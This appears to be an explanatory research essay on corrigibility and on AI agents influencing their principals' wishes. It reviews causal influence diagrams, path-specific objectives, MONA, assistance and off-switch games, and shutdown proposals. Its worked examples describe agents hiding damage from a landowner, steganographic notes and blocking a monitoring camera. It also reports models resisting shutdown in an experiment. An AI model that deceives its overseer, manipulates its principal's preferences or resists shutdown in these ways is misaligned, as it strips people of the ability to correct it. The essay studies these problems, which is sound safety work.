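If developers caught agents hiding the deer damage in an experiment of this kind, they could penalise them for it. But they would have to notice it each time, and decide which influences on a client are acceptable. Some researchers have instead tried to change the agent's goal so that the agent gains nothing by influencing the client. They first need a way to tell, from the description of a goal, whether influencing the client would help the agent achieve it.

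### Drawing the agent's reasons

A *causal influence diagram* is a drawing of a decision and its consequences. It has three kinds of node, joined by arrows:

- **Decision nodes** stand for what the agent chooses, such as what to put in the monthly report.
- **Chance nodes** stand for other things that can vary, such as the weather or what the landowner wants.
- **Utility nodes** stand for the agent's score. No arrows lead out of them.

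An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. If the second is a decision, the arrow means that the agent knows about the first when it chooses. The arrows can't form a loop, so a diagram covering several years needs a separate node for the landowner's wishes in each year.

For an agent whose goal is a finished wood, one chain of arrows runs like this:

report → her later wishes → her instructions → the wood → score

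Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such chains to define an *instrumental control incentive*. Take an agent that already follows a best policy. Leave its action as it is, but give one variable *X* the value it would have had if the agent had chosen some other action *d*. The agent has a control incentive over *X* if, for every best policy, this changes the expected score:

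E[*U* with *X* as it would be after *d*] ≠ E[*U*]

Checking this directly requires figures for every effect, but Everitt and colleagues prove that the arrows alone are enough to tell whether any figures could create the incentive. Some could if and only if a path leads from the decision to *X* and on to the utility. Even with such a path, the real figures might not create the incentive. The test also can't measure how strong an incentive is, and its result may be wrong if the diagram is wrong.

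According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent can bring about an outcome intentionally only if one of these paths runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) applies the diagrams to another problem, how to get an AI system to report what it knows.

### Clicks and predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a system that recommends posts and is scored on the user's clicks. The posts affect her opinions, and her opinions affect what she clicks on, so a path runs from the posts through her opinions to the score. As in Russell's social media example, the system may score higher by making her more predictable, perhaps with posts that stir strong emotions.

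Suppose the system can show a user ten gardening posts or ten angry political ones (the figures here are invented). With her original opinions, she would click on five of the gardening posts or four of the political ones. But the political posts make her angrier, so she clicks on seven of them. A system that maximizes actual clicks will show her the political posts. If she saw those posts but kept the opinions she would have had after the gardening ones, her clicks would fall from seven to four. The system therefore has a control incentive over her opinions.

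Everitt and colleagues propose scoring the system on the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. Politics now scores four and gardening scores five, so the system shows her gardening posts. No arrow leads from her later opinions to the score, so the system gains nothing by changing them. It still has a reason to find posts she would like.

The remedy can fail if developers train the predicting model on the wrong data. A model that learns from people who have already read a run of angry posts will predict seven clicks, so the score will again include the benefit of influence. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered that post by itself.

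Even a system with the right model can change people's opinions. A second user might have clicked on six of the political posts before reading any of them. The redesigned system shows her the political posts, and she becomes angrier too. Her anger adds nothing to the score, so the system has no control incentive. It still has an influence incentive in the broader sense used in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, if she would have stayed calm had the system done nothing.

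The same remedy doesn't work for the landowner. Even if the designers score her agent by what she wanted in the first month, she can still cancel, so the agent's report can still affect the wood by changing what she later wants. The recommender's predicted clicks don't depend on what the user later does, but the wood has to grow in a field that the landowner can sell.

### Leaving a benefit out of the goal

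Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a way to deal with such paths. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify what we want for it and easy to harm it deliberately. A person's political beliefs are one example. Writing a reward for the right beliefs would be difficult and perhaps wrong, so they exclude from the agent's score any benefit it gets through the delicate part.

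For the landowner's agent, this could work as follows:

1. The designers choose a default action, such as sending her a full report.
2. They estimate how her wishes would develop after that action.
3. For each action the agent considers, they calculate the effects on everything else, but use her wishes from step 2.
4. The agent picks the action with the highest score.

In symbols, the agent maximises

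E[*U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*))],

where *a* is the action it is considering, *ā* is the default and *Z*(*ā*) is how her wishes would develop after the default.

Suppose a finished wood is worth 50 units to the agent. After a full report, there is a 20% chance that she cancels, in which case the agent gets nothing. If the agent leaves out the deer damage, the chance falls to 5%, but the agent loses 1 unit by rewriting the report.

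| | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| **Send the full report** | 40 | 40 |
| **Leave out the deer damage** | 46.5 | 39 |

The ordinary agent hides the damage. An agent with the path-specific score has no reason to, because its score is calculated with a 20% chance of cancellation whichever report the principal reads, so hiding the damage would only waste a unit.

This protects her from lock-in and steering, but not from blocking. If the agent can lock her out of the account for 1 unit, it will score 49, because she can't cancel even if she wants to. The designers would have to treat her power to give instructions as delicate too, and score the agent as if she had the access she would have had after the default.

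### If the diagram is wrong

Designers must identify a path before they can exclude it. They have to decide which facts about the landowner count as her wishes, and be able to observe those facts at least in part. They also have to estimate what would happen if her wishes developed as they would after one report while the wood developed as it would after another, a combination that never occurs. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments can't generally identify such effects beyond a single step, so designers must rely on a simulation or make further assumptions.

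A wrong forecast of the principal's wishes leads to bad planning. Suppose the agent's goal also counts her money, and a break clause costs 3 units but would save her 30 if she cancelled. If there is a 20% chance that she will cancel, the clause saves her 6 units on average, so the agent should buy it. If the designers make the agent assume that her present wishes won't change, it puts the chance of cancellation at zero and doesn't buy the clause. It still has no reason to change her mind, because the forecast stays the same whatever it does.

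A wrong diagram is more serious because it can restore the agent's reason to influence the landowner. For example, the designers might treat her wishes as delicate but her energy as an ordinary fact. The agent could then gain by sending her forty-page reports, since she may end up too exhausted to cancel even if she wants her fields back. Similarly, if the designers update the forecast from her replies to the agent, the agent can improve its score by influencing what she writes.

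Farquhar and colleagues tested their method, path-specific scoring, on the simulated news site of Krueger and colleagues, where readers become more interested in whatever they see. Over 100 runs, it added less than 15% to the training time and didn't meaningfully reduce accuracy. It slowed the change in readers' interests but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations changed readers' interests somewhat, and an accurate recommender changed them faster because it kept showing people the same topic.

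Krueger and colleagues had earlier tried moving recommenders between audiences, so that each would be less likely to benefit from the readers it had changed. In the new test, this slowed the change in readers at first but eventually increased it, because it made the recommenders more accurate.

### Approval instead of outcomes

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a method for training language-model agents, uses the same test. It rewards each step for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later. The overseer must judge this without seeing what follows. An agent trained this way has a control incentive only over the states and rewards of the present step, whereas in ordinary training it has one over all later states and rewards.

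In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very simple tests, which made the program trivial to write. With MONA, the model scored lower during training but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests. MONA also prevented one agent from hiding an applicant's nationality in coded notes for a loan decision, and another from blocking a camera that counted its deliveries.

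None of these experiments involved a person whose preferences could change. An agent trained this way would gain nothing today by making the landowner easier to please next year. But if she is the overseer, it has a reason to make this month's plan look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. The agent also can't learn good plans that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for present systems.

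### Being unsure what she wants

The designs so far try to make influencing the principal useless to the agent. In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine have the same payoffs, which depend on the person's preferences. Only the person knows these preferences, so the machine has a reason to learn about them from her. The machine starts with a probability for each thing she might want and updates these probabilities as it watches what she does. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes building AI systems on this basis, with human preferences as their only objective and human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them.

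*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows why such a machine might let people stop it. The machine can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and give the person a chance to switch it off. A rational person will stop the plan only if it is bad for her, so her decision gives the machine useful evidence about whether the plan is good for her.

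Suppose the landowner's agent is considering cutting down an old hedge to make room for oaks. The landowner will gain 10 units if she wants this and lose 10 if she doesn't. The table gives the agent's expected score, first if she always answers correctly and then if she answers incorrectly 5% of the time.

| Agent's confidence that she wants it | Fell the hedge without asking | Ask, if she is never wrong | Ask, if she is wrong 5% of the time |
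|---|---|---|---|
| **60%** | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| **90%** | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| **95%** | 9 | 9.5 | 9 |
| **99%** | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| **100%** | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

When the agent is 60% confident, it gains 4 units by asking a landowner who is never wrong. At 99%, it gains only 0.1, so even a small loss from asking would deter it. If she is sometimes wrong, the agent does better without asking her once its confidence exceeds her reliability, which is 95% here.

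Sometimes we would want an agent to withhold its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. But an agent that wrongly believed it knew the landowner's preferences would also withhold the switch from her. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a person of limited rationality. The agent must be uncertain about her preferences to leave its off switch working, though uncertainty alone may not be enough.

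### Confidence in the wrong answer

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes cases in which errors a programmer might make in specifying the set of possible reward functions remove the agent's incentive to follow shutdown commands. The agent interprets everything a person does using its model of her. If the model leaves out what she wants, the agent can't learn it from her objections.

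Yudkowsky and Russell disagreed about how serious this problem is in an exchange published in the Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Yudkowsky argued that an agent stops deferring before it is certain, once it expects to find no more evidence worth collecting. It can foresee that point, so it has a reason to resist shutdown now, keep learning about people, and later act on what it has learned. Russell replied that the example behind this argument requires a starting model that assigns zero probability to the truth. He added that if the agent's final view of what people want were only 0.1% off, they would still get at least 99.9% of the benefit. Yudkowsky expected any rule we know how to write down to end up much more than 0.1% off.

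*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that the starting model can cause trouble even if it doesn't rule out the truth. In its example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. After two blocks, the first shape, which she wants, needs the next block at the side. The second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot interprets her moves as if she were working alone, so it expects her to place the next block at the side with probability 1 if she wants the first shape and 1/2 if she wants the second.

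Suppose the robot starts with a 30% belief in the right shape. If she puts her block at the side, its belief rises to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.46.

This is still less than half, so the robot completes the wrong shape. It does the same if she puts the block on top. Whenever the robot initially assigns the wrong shape a probability above two-thirds, she cannot prevent this.

The robot does better if it assumes that she chooses her moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape could have shown this by putting a block on top, so a block at the side clearly signals that she wants the first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this assumption lets her correct the robot whatever it believed at the start, but only in games where each goal has an action that can distinguish it from the others. A landowner's reply to a long report may not distinguish between goals so clearly.

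The number of possible goals has been another obstacle. Earlier experiments with assistance games mostly used about ten or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰. Including so many goals makes designers less likely to leave out the right one by accident, but the AI may still assign it little probability.

### When the answer can be changed

Most work on assistance games assumes that the assistant can't change what the person wants. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows the person's preferences to differ from round to round, but fixes the whole sequence before play begins, so the assistant has to keep up with the changes but can't cause any.

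Without this assumption, the agent could influence the landowner's answer instead of learning from it. Suppose it is 60% confident that she wants the hedge felled, and that talking her into wanting this would lower its score by 1. Asking an accurate landowner scores 6, as before. If the goal counts what she wants afterwards, persuading her first scores 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent will do that. Its uncertainty about what she wants doesn't protect her, because it can remove that uncertainty by persuading her.

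If the goal counts what the principal wanted before any persuasion, persuading her is a mistake, because she will say yes whatever she originally wanted and the agent will learn nothing from her answer. Felling the hedge is then worth an expected 2 units, which the effort of persuading her reduces to 1. The agent therefore has a reason to keep her answer honest, but only until she gives it. If she says yes and the work will take a year, the agent then has the usual reason to stop her from changing her mind.

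Russell lists the incentive to make people easier to satisfy as an open problem for his approach. Combining an assistance game with a path-specific goal might help, but the designers would then have to separate what the agent learns about the principal's wishes from how it influences those wishes.

### Indifference and protection

Even if designers remove every reason for the landowner's agent to influence her, it may still change what she wants, and it has no reason to help her if someone else does.

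*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* illustrates this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way scores 1. The short way scores 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific goal takes the long way, because its score is calculated as if the person would stay on the path whatever the agent did.

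The researchers then gave this second agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. When it accidentally knocks the person into the river, it takes the short way. It can't pull the person out, and its goal would give it no reason to do so if it could. The researchers think adapting like this is often what we want. For example, a landowner who has come to like scrub for her own reasons needs an agent that will act on her new wish. But the agent would adapt in the same way if a timber merchant had flattered her into selling the trees.

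The agent would also be careless about how it affects her. If two kinds of report served the wood equally well, but one made her dread hearing about it, the agent would send that one to save a minute's work. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt say that removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate part of the world is *stable*, meaning that unintended effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives any amount of fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people hear from many sides. The wishes of a landowner who lives alone and hears mostly from her agent may be less stable. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a person's wishes are stable.

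The designers could reward the agent for protecting her from the merchant, but its score would then depend on what happens to her wishes. That would restore the path they had removed and again give the agent a reason to control what she wants. It might decide that her brother was as bad an influence as the merchant.

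## Keeping the principal able to change course

An agent that considered the landowner's brother a bad influence could keep him away from her and still obey all her instructions. If it also controls what she reads about the wood and whom she talks to, it may determine whether she ever wants to redirect it. She is then not in control of the agent, even if it stops planting as soon as she tells it to.

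As an invented example, suppose a hundred landowners employ agents like this, and 20 of the landowners would cancel within six years if nobody influenced them. The agents keep 15 of those 20 interested and obey the other five at once. An inspector who checks how the agents respond to cancellations will find that they obeyed all five, but will find no record of the 15 cancellations they prevented.

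Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets its principal correct, redirect or shut it down, and doesn't undermine her ability to do so. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* lists four requirements from the 2015 paper that introduced the term. The agent must tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures that break, and it should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as the system changes. The second requirement protects the programmers' freedom to decide that they want to correct the agent, and researchers have found it much harder to specify than the first.

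### Corrigibility as the only goal

An agent with a job to finish has a reason to resist correction. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose removing that reason by giving an AI system the single overriding objective of empowering its principal to guide, correct and control it. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, argues in *0. CAST*, an overview of the proposal, that training an agent to be corrigible as just one of several desirable properties is likely to be a bad idea.

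An agent of this kind would plant the landowner's trees because her instructions are one way she controls it. It wouldn't value the wood for its own sake, so it would lose nothing if she cancelled. Potham and Harms give examples that could teach a system this idea. In one, a principal tells the agent to throw away all the food in a pantry, and the agent gives the unexpired tins to a food bank. Potham and Harms mark this as a failure because the agent is pursuing something other than the principal's control. In another, the agent finds a refrigerator door open and closes it, because spoiled food can't be restored. It then tells the principal, who may have left the door open for a reason. Potham and Harms plan to test whether such systems gradually disempower or manipulate their principals, but the paper is a research agenda and has no results.

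Harms distinguishes this goal from giving people what they want. In his example, it is Monday and a man wants to become someone who will want to exercise on Tuesday, but he doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his brain. An agent that served his wants might rearrange it anyway. Harms's corrigible agent would leave him alone unless he told it otherwise, even if his distrust was unjustified.

### A formula for control

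Harms has tried to express the goal mathematically, beginning with a measure of a person's *power* over some part of the world. The formula supposes that her real values are *v′*, drawn at random from a fixed range of possible values in which simpler ones are more likely. It draws another set of values, *v*, in the same way. It then compares what happens if she acts as someone with values *v* would act with what happens if she acts on her own:

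power = E[*v*(outcome if she acts on *v*)] − E[*v*(outcome if she acts on *v′*)]

Both outcomes get their scores from *v*. The difference is large if she gets what she asks for, even when her request doesn't match her real values, and small if what happens depends instead on somebody's guess about her.

Harms's example is a queen who can eat pizza, cake or broccoli. Values *v* rate these at 80, 10 and −50, an average of 13.3. Someone with those values orders pizza 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. The queen's power over her diet then depends on her servants:

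| What the servants do | Average score if she orders by *v* | Her power |
|---|---|---|
| **Serve her order 70% of the time, and each other dish 15%** | 44.5 | 31 |
| **Always serve her order** | 70 | 57 |
| **Read her face and serve her real favourite, whatever she orders** | 13.3 | 0 |

The servants in the last row may please her most, but she has no power over her diet because her orders make no difference.

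Maximising power alone wouldn't protect her values. Harms points out that the agent would reshape what she wants if this gave her more power. It might, for example, turn the landowner into someone who gives clearer orders. He therefore multiplies the gain in power by a measure of how little the agent has changed her values:

corrigibility = (power under the agent's policy − power if it does nothing) × similarity

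Similarity runs from 0 to 1. It compares how likely the principal is to hold each possible set of values under the agent's policy with how likely she would be to do so if the agent did nothing. Carroll and colleagues use a similar inaction baseline.

The penalty discourages influence but doesn't rule it out. Suppose there is a 20% chance that she will want her fields back if the agent does nothing, and that its influence would reduce this to 5%. By one measure Harms suggests, the similarity would be about 0.91. The agent would still influence her if doing so increased its gain in power by more than about 10%.

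### What the penalty gets wrong

Harms concedes that the penalty would discourage the agent even from talking about the history of philosophy, since this might change the principal's values in ways she would welcome on reflection. The agent might also try to make her unlearn whatever she had picked up from it. Steve Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the human brain, argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that Harms understates the problem, because even a true fact can change what a person wants. (A later note in the essay allows that this may be an overstatement.)

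One reader suggested that each instruction could permit a certain amount of influence over the principal. A request for philosophy lessons would permit the usual effects of such lessons, but not the effects of lessons designed to convert the principal. Harms found this promising but worried that a propagandist might offer the agent useful resources in return for brainwashing its principal, and that the agent could use all of its permitted influence to do so. Both the kind and the amount of influence would therefore have to be ordinary.

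The penalty can also stop the agent from protecting its principal. If a timber merchant would have flattered the landowner into selling the trees, an agent that keeps him away changes what she ends up wanting, and it is penalized for this even if she asked it to keep him away. Harms accepts the objection and adds that the agent might manipulate her on the merchant's behalf, to give her the values she would have had without its protection.

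Harms's remedy is to make the comparison over a single short step. He imagines an agent that has a one in 10³⁰ chance each minute of freezing for that minute. The baseline is then what the landowner would value if the agent froze for one minute, which is close to what she values now. An agent judged this way could keep the merchant out at her request. Harms would also have the agent concentrate on the present. If the score gave every moment equal weight, the landowner's first instruction would influence the agent forever, and it might refuse to shut down in case she found it useful later.

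Small changes could still add up. As an invented example, suppose each of the agent's monthly reports lowers the chance that the landowner loses interest that month from 0.3% to 0.1%. Compared with a month's silence, each report would lower the agent's score by less than a thousandth. Over fifteen years, the chance that she loses interest would fall from about 42% to about 16%. An agent that cared only about her present power might have no reason to keep her interested, but the penalty would do little to discourage it. Even with the short comparison, the philosophy lesson would still be penalized, since a good argument can change someone's mind very quickly.

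Another reader asked why the agent wouldn't leave the queen's values alone and get her to order pizza every time, since pizza is easy to provide. Harms replied that she would then have no power. If she orders pizza whatever her values are, both halves of the formula give the same result and the difference is zero. If the agent decides only a third of her orders, and her servants obey every order, she loses a third of her power.

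This is a strength of the formula, because it protects what people ask for as well as what they value. But the queen gives a single order for one meal, while the landowner may want to give a second instruction to end a fifteen-year project that the first one started. The same reader asked whether an agent would interfere with an order to stop a task it had already begun, and Harms left the question for a longer answer.

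### Why Harms withdrew the formula

In 2025, Harms reported a worse flaw. An agent that knows both what a person values and what she asks for can behave differently when the two match. Suppose, with invented figures, that the landowner is equally likely to value a wood or a pasture. She scores the one she values at 1, the other at 0 and poisoned ground at −10. An obedient agent gives her whatever she requests. A ruinous agent poisons the ground if her request matches her values, and otherwise gives her what she requests.

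| | *v* and *v′* are the same | *v* and *v′* differ | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Obedient agent** | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
| **Ruinous agent** | 0 | 1 − (−10) = 11 | 5.5 |

The ruinous agent scores higher because the formula subtracts the outcome in which she asks for what she really values, so making that outcome terrible raises the agent's score. Real people mostly ask for what they value, so this agent would nearly always poison the ground.

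Harms considered removing the subtraction, but the agent would then tend to respond to unclear instructions by doing whatever suited the most typical values, which might mean gathering power for itself. He recommends keeping the formula only as a cautionary example.

Harms still thinks corrigibility is the most promising target, but he is less confident that developers could reach it gradually. Potham and Harms had suggested that corrigibility might reinforce itself, because an agent that wants to empower its principal will look for ways to do it better. Harms now warns that a small improvement in corrigibility might require a very different system. Developers might also remove every sign of trouble they know how to look for and be left with an agent that only seems safe.

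### Accepting a new goal

Harms wants corrigibility to replace an agent's other goals. By contrast, Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, takes almost any goal and adjusts it so that the agent will accept a new one. The method has three main steps:

1. The designers give the agent a free way to refuse a change of goal.
2. They score each action by how well it would serve the original goal if the agent refused any change.
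3. They give the action that score whether or not the agent actually refuses, and add a small bonus for accepting.

Suppose the landowner is about to cancel. A finished wood is worth 10 units to the agent, blocking her message would subtract 2, and the bonus for accepting the cancellation is 0.1.

| | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Plant and refuse the change** | 10 | 10 |
| **Plant and accept the change** | 0 | 10.1 |
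| **Block the message and refuse any change** | 8 | 8 |
| **Block the message but accept any change** | 8 | 8.1 |

With the original goal, the agent refuses the change, or blocks the message if it can't refuse, while with the transformed goal it plants until the message comes and then accepts the change. Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, the transformed goal gives the agent no reason to avoid changes sent through the proper channel and doesn't reduce its performance before such a change arrives. In one small simulation, agents could disable two tiles that might shut them down, only one of which was a proper channel. Agents with the transformed goal usually disabled only the other tile, while agents trained in other ways almost never did this.

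The method discourages some attempts to influence what the principal wants. If talking the landowner out of cancelling takes any effort or resources, the agent does better to plant and accept the change of goal. But Hudson notes that the method doesn't strictly discourage ways of preventing a change that take no effort or resources. Leaving the deer damage out of a report may even save the agent some work.

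The agent also benefits from the landowner's interest in other ways. If she loses interest, she may sell the field or stop paying the planters, and neither would change the agent's goal. The score in the second step assumes that the agent keeps its goal, but not that she keeps helping. The agent therefore still has a reason for lock-in if it depends on her for more than instructions.

### Having no preference for a longer run

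Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, focuses on shutdown and sets aside changes of goal. He proposes training agents to have preferences between runs of the same length, but none between a shorter run and a longer one. In his example, an agent that makes paperclips can either let people shut it down or spend some effort resisting.

| | Paperclips if it runs for one step | Paperclips if it runs for two | Chance of running for two | Expected paperclips |
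|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Allow shutdown** | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| **Resist shutdown** | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises paperclips will resist shutdown, because resisting makes a longer run more likely. Thornley's agent compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each run length. At both lengths, it makes one more paperclip if it allows shutdown, so it doesn't resist.

Thornley counts manipulating a user to avoid an early shutdown as resisting, but doesn't count satisfying the user. His proposal therefore covers that kind of manipulation if it uses up something the agent values. It doesn't cover a landowner who keeps the agent running but gives it a different job. The agent would run equally long whether it spent nine years restoring pasture or finishing the wood, so Thornley's agent may prefer to finish the wood. In the lock-in example, it was worth giving up 5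 units to remove a 20% chance of losing 50, and it would still be worth it if the landowner would redirect the agent instead of switching it off.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that such agents sacrifice too much for safety. In one of its examples, an agent collects coins in a game that lasts two steps, unless it presses a button that adds three more. An agent trained on Thornley's principle chooses at random between the short game and the long one, however many coins the long game offers. The paper compares this agent to a man who decides not to pay his taxes because he will be richer that way whether or not he goes to jail, forgetting that not paying makes jail more likely.

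The paper sets manipulation aside. It compares a well-behaved AI to a dog that would like to eat something disgusting but prefers to drop it once its owner asks. This is a good model of accepting a correction. But the dog's preference for dropping it has no effect until the owner notices, and the dog might be quite happy for him not to notice.

The paper also discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen AI models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When instructed to allow shutdown, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 resisted 2% of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. The experiment tested whether the models would accept being switched off, and it included no person whose mind they could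 have changed.

| Proposal | A new goal | Shutdown | Influence on what the principal wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harms's formula** | Meant to ensure acceptance | Meant to ensure acceptance | Penalises all of it, but Harms has withdrawn the formula |
| **Hudson** | Ensures acceptance | Ensures acceptance | Covers costly influence meant to prevent a change of goal |
| **Thornley** | Not covered | Ensures acceptance if resisting is costly | Covers costly influence meant to prevent shutdown |
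| ***Revisiting the shutdown problem*** | Not covered | Asks for acceptance when the alternative is catastrophe | Set aside |

### Whether manipulation can be defined

Hudson's and Thornley's methods don't need to define manipulation, which may be why they are easier to state precisely. Byrnes doubts that anyone can define it in a way that would help build a safe AI. We usually say that Bob manipulated Ahmed if Ahmed's action came from Bob's will and not Ahmed's own. If Bob lies about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the result back to Bob. This treats a person's will as having no causes, but everyone's wishes have causes, including hunger, upbringing and the last conversation they had. The better an AI could predict the landowner, the more trouble it would have telling which of her wishes began with her.

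Whether we call an influence "counsel" or "manipulation" also depends on whether we think it was good for the person. A precise definition would have to separate the two without relying on that judgment.

Byrnes considers several ways to keep the principal able to change course. An AI could push a person only towards what she would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering but doesn't know how to train an AI to want it. Alternatively, an AI could give people information without caring what they end up wanting. This fits our intuitions well, but Byrnes thinks such an AI would be a poor teacher. To explain something difficult, an AI has to notice where someone is confused and keep trying until she understands, and what she understands affects what she wants.

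The best reply is that training may not need a definition of manipulation. Courts decide by looking at cases whether someone put undue pressure on an elderly person to change a will, and Harms would likewise rely on carefully chosen examples. The reader who raised the problem of outside manipulation worried that the examples might contain several incompatible ideas of manipulation, and that luck would determine which one the system learned. Harms accepted that the examples would be a mixture at first, but he would choose only cautious and uncontroversial ones. He would start with a small set of familiar tasks and try to list everything that would count as manipulation in them. He would teach the system to be passive everywhere else, then gradually relax that restriction.

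Byrnes has a different worry about learning from human judgment. An AI that learns from the people around it what counts as acceptable influence could shift their standards if those standards obstruct its goal. Byrnes makes this argument about AI modelled on the brain and offers no opinion on language models. Clear examples could probably teach an agent not to drug the landowner or forge her letters, but they are less useful if the agent has a strong reason to influence her, since it would gain most from methods nobody had thought to include.

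OpenAI also relies on judgment more than on a definition. Its Model Spec, which publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave, has been organised around five values since October 2026: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and OpenAI treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. This helps a landowner who has told her agent to stop. If she is only beginning to lose interest, she hasn't given an instruction yet, so her protection depends more on how a model interprets honesty and human agency.

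### When the principal is an institution or a society

An institution's preferences can change as its members are replaced, even if no individual changes their mind. Suppose the landowner leaves the wood to a trust with five trustees who all like trees, and all five eventually retire. If each new trustee is equally likely to prefer trees or pasture, there is a 50% chance that most of them will prefer pasture. But suppose the agent draws up the shortlists, and this lowers each new trustee's chance of preferring pasture to 20%. The chance of a majority for pasture then falls to about 6%, although the agent hasn't persuaded anybody. A penalty for changing people's values would not apply to this unless it also covered the trust's values.

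Societies change their minds partly through their norms. Byrnes imagines an AI that wants people to feel pleasure and also wants to respect social norms. If the norms don't allow it to keep everyone permanently blissful, it might gradually change the norms until they do, perhaps without intending to. It would respect the current norms at each stage. The landowner has a brother, a lawyer and a second forester who might notice what her agent was doing. A society that took most of its advice from a few similar systems would have fewer outsiders to warn it.

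People might also choose lock-in deliberately. In *AGI and Lock-in*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most kinds of work as well as people) would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values and build institutions that pursue them for millions of years or more. This claim does not cover how likely people are to do so. The founders of such an institution would be like Parfit's young nobleman, except that they would bind other people's descendants as well as their own later selves.

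An agent that is perfectly corrigible to the founders keeps them able to change course, but it will also hold everyone else to the founders' values if they order it to. Potham and Harms recognise that their proposal needs rules for the people in charge. They suggest audits, legal liability, and technical limits that would prevent some harmful actions whatever the principal commanded. They leave control by teams and democratic bodies to later research.

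A society may also come to depend on its AI systems so heavily that switching them off would do more harm than leaving them on. Hudson describes this as a limit on what corrigibility can achieve, since an agent's willingness to accept a new goal is useful only if someone can work out a better one. If the systems' work became too complicated to understand, people might be free to want a change but not know what to ask for.
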